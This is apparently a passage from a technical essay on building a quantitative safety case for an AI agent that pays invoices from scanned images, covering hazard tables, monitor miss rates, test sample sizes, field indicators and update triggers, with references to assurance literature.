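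The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, and an agent that handles 500 invoices a day would need at least 118 days to meet each one once. CUBICS also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so a rate can stay high after performance has dropped. If the system mistakes foggy images for clear-day ones or the reverse, the difference between the foggy and clear-day rates shrinks.

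### A safety case for the invoice agent

The company's main claim might be that, within the agent's operating domain, misread images cause fewer than 5 harmful payments in 100,000. A payment is harmful if the company can't reverse it without outside help. Four subclaims support the main claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has identified the hazardous conditions | The hazard table, and a trial in which staff traced every wrong payment to its cause | A wrong payment whose cause is not in the table |
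| The monitor detects misreadings in time | Miss rates for each condition, and logs that show each alarm before the click on "Pay" | Too many misses on very faint scans, or an alarm that comes after the payment |
| The fallback is safe | Tests that interrupt a payment at every step, and a review queue that contains known errors | A stopped invoice that the agent later pays twice, or reviewers who approve the known errors |
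| The evidence matches deployment | A comparison of test scans with live ones, and a record of model and software versions | An unapproved version, or live scans outside the tested range |

The last column follows *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), who go through a safety case element by element and ask what could happen in operation to make each one false. So before the system goes into use, the developer knows what to monitor.

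The risk product connects the subclaims to the main claim. Degraded scans cause 2.5 harmful payments in 100,000, which leaves 2.5 of the permitted 5 for everything else, including stale screenshots. If misread clear scans add another 5, the agent exceeds the limit. The company would then need a check that also works on clear scans, such as a separate text recognizer that reads the amount again.

The product is correct only if the fallback prevents harm from every detected error. If reviewers suffer the same alarm fatigue as in the 10,000-click example, 28% of errors get through instead of 10%. The risk from degraded scans then rises to 7 in 100,000, which is above the limit, even though the monitor works as well as it did in the test.

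The evidence for the hazard table is the weakest of the four. A trial shows only the causes that occur during it. For example, a company that has used the accounting software for a month may never have seen its year-end screens.

### How many errors a test needs

To claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of errors, the company must test it on about 300 independent errors and find no misses, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9%. This is the same calculation as for glare. If the monitor misses one error, the test needs 473 errors in total. Showing that it misses fewer than 10%, which is enough for the risk product above, takes only 29 errors with no misses.

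The test must include 300 errors by the agent. The agent misreads a degraded scan in 0.5% of payments, so collecting that many errors would take 60,000 payments, or 120 working days. The company will therefore probably make degraded scans itself. If it blurs 30 invoices in ten ways each and the monitor treats all ten versions of an invoice alike, the test has only 30 independent cases. Even if the monitor caught every error, the result would then support a claim that its miss rate is below about 10%, rather than 1%.

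A large total can also include only a small sample from the worst condition. If 20 of the 300 errors come from very faint scans, catching all 20 shows only that the miss rate on such scans is below 14%.

In an example from *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022), a monitor detects 85 of about 200 missed stop signs, or 42.5%. With 99.99% confidence, the developer can claim only that the monitor detects at least 30% of missed signs.

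Wrong labels in the test data can make failures look like correct answers, so the limit on failures must be stricter when labels may be wrong. In a simpler version of the example, without a monitor, the network must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 stop signs. If one label in 1,000 may be wrong, it must miss fewer than 64. An employee who labels faint invoices can mistake a 1 for a 7, so the company should take the true amounts from the suppliers' electronic records where it can.

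### Field indicators

After deployment, the company must check whether its figures still hold. The UL 4600 standard uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each linked to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators can warn earlier. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) recommends indicators for detailed subclaims, since these can reveal a problem before an accident.

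For the invoice agent, harmful payments are too rare to give good warning that the monitor is getting worse. With 2,500 payments a week, the risk product predicts one harmful payment every 16 weeks. If the monitor's miss rate rose to 80%, there would be one every two weeks, and the company might lose money several times before it recognized a pattern.

The share of degraded scans is a faster indicator. The safety case assumes 1%, or about 25 a week. An alarm threshold of 38 a week would cause a false alarm about once every two years, and the company would notice within a week if the number of degraded scans doubled.

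The monitor's log can't show which errors it missed, so staff also have to audit payments it accepted. At the assumed rates, only about one payment in 2,000 contains a missed error from a degraded scan, so auditing a random sample of 100 payments a week would find one about every 20 weeks. But the monitor accepts only about 14 payments with degraded scans a week, and auditing all of them would find about one missed error a week. The company needs a simple measure of image quality to find these scans.

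An audit also needs good records. Liu and colleagues recommend that an agent's software record what it observed, selected, did and verified. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a tamper-evident log against safety rules. When the agent breaks a rule, the monitor pauses it, rolls back an action or alerts a person. To cover perception errors, the log should include the exact image the model received.

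An ordinary average changes slowly when a detector starts to perform badly. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, studied this with a traffic cone detector that had found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. In use, their program examines ten frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half the nearby cones. Adding ten frames with five violations to the test results would lower the average only from 95.6% to 95.4%. Their rule also moves some of the belief in the safety claim directly to disbelief, so confidence falls at once and recovers slowly.

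The resulting number is useful for deciding when to investigate, but it is not an estimated error rate. The simulator also gave Herd and Heinemann the true position of every cone, whereas the invoice agent's company learns the true amounts only from audits, supplier records or complaints.

### When the argument no longer holds

Some changes affect a number in the argument but leave its structure valid. If one supplier buys a poor scanner and the share of degraded scans rises from 1% to 3%, the risk from such scans triples to 7.5 in 100,000, and the agent no longer meets its target. The company could send that supplier's invoices to a person until the supplier fixes the problem.

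A model update affects more of the evidence for the invoice agent than it does in ISCaP. In ISCaP, a new perception component leaves the scenarios and test images unchanged, so the developer only has to measure its errors again. For the invoice agent, the monitor's miss rate also changes, because it depends on which errors the model makes. The new version may correctly read some of the scans behind the 300 old test errors, and its new errors may be harder to detect. A better model can also be more expensive to test. If it misreads 10% of degraded scans instead of 50%, the company needs about 3,000 such scans instead of 600 to find 300 errors.

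For a new application, the company has to start the safety case again by identifying the hazards. An agent that has learned to pay invoices safely might also be able to fill in payroll forms, but misreading a bank account on those forms could affect every employee. Tests on invoices would provide little evidence about this risk.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest triggers for cars that would also suit an agent, such as an unapproved software version, images outside the tested range, or a miss rate 10% above the rate in tests. When a trigger fires, the operator identifies every claim it affects, then either explains why those claims still hold or restricts the system until they do. A company that rents its model may not learn of an update in time, so it should ask the provider for a version that won't change or rerun a small test every day.

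### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers and researchers have also proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that these systems are safety-critical in some deployments, because a failure could kill people or cause major damage. The paper describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system.

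Dynamic safety cases would add new evidence continuously. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) provides templates for them but lists three obstacles: too much operational data, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards and tools. Updating the numbers automatically is much easier than updating the argument. The invoice agent's software could update the share of degraded scans every night, but a person would still have to decide whether a redesigned payment page creates a hazard that is missing from the table.

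Safety cases for general agents have given little attention to visual perception. A related case, in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), covers SimLingo, a system that drives a simulated car from camera images and language instructions. The case lists correct processing of the camera images as a goal, but it develops only the parts about whether the car rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. The paper leaves inconsistent perception and the handling of uncertainty to future work.

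Herd and Heinemann make a safety argument about visual perception, but for a cone detector, which is only one component of a car. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) is closer to the invoice agent. It treats a click on a misperceived screen as a security problem and proposes a check outside the agent's own perception. Its tests are evidence for a possible monitor but don't form a safety case.

No known published safety case follows a computer-use agent's visual errors from hazards to field data. The case for the invoice agent therefore combines methods that researchers have tested separately, mostly on cars, and nobody has shown that the methods work together in an office.

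### Objections and replies

ISCaP's calculation allows for conditions that nobody has thought of, which partly answers the common objection that a safety case can't cover them. For these residual conditions, Salay and colleagues suggest using a US list of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. But that list describes human drivers, and no comparable list exists for software agents.

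Kläs and colleagues instead make the worst-case assumption that every use outside the operating domain is a failure. If one invoice in 10,000 is outside the domain and escapes the checks, this assumption adds 10 harmful payments in 100,000 to the estimate, twice the company's limit. They accept simple domain checks with a measurable effect, such as checking a car's GPS position, as evidence for lowering the estimate. They advise against counting detectors of unfamiliar images in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the domain. Such detectors are still worth having as a final safeguard.

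For the invoice agent, narrow permissions and a payment limit also restrict the damage from surprises. These arguments work less well for a general assistant that may open any application. Its domain has no clear boundary, so its developer can't measure how often it leaves that domain, and a numerical claim about all its uses would have little support.

Another objection is that multiplying rough estimates creates false precision. If each of the four factors in the risk product could be twice as high as estimated, the true risk could be 16 times as high. The company should therefore use upper limits, as ISCaP does. But if each limit has 95% confidence, there is up to a 20% chance that at least one of the four is wrong. For 95% confidence in all four together, the company could set each at 98.75%, which raises the number of errors needed for the 1% claim from 300 to about 440.

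Precise-looking figures are still useful for comparison. In the example with mild and severe scans, they show that the company would gain more by rejecting the few severe scans than by improving the monitor on the others. Fairly large errors in the estimates would not change that conclusion, though they would change the figure of 2.5 harmful payments in 100,000.

A monitor allows a weaker model to meet the same risk target, and critics can also object to this. In Kläs and colleagues' stop-sign example, the monitor raises the highest permitted failure rate for the network from 0.15% to 0.21%. For the invoice agent, a model that misreads 50% of degraded scans with a monitor that misses 10% of the errors gives the same risk as a model that misreads 25% with a monitor that misses 20%. But the weaker model causes 450 justified alarms per 100,000 payments, compared with 200 for the stronger one,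 which gives reviewers more work and more chances to approve an error.

Kläs and colleagues therefore add a separate branch to the safety case. It requires the developer to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, even if the system already meets its numerical target. If the invoice company could halve its misreadings by asking suppliers for electronic invoices, it would have to do so or explain why that was impractical.
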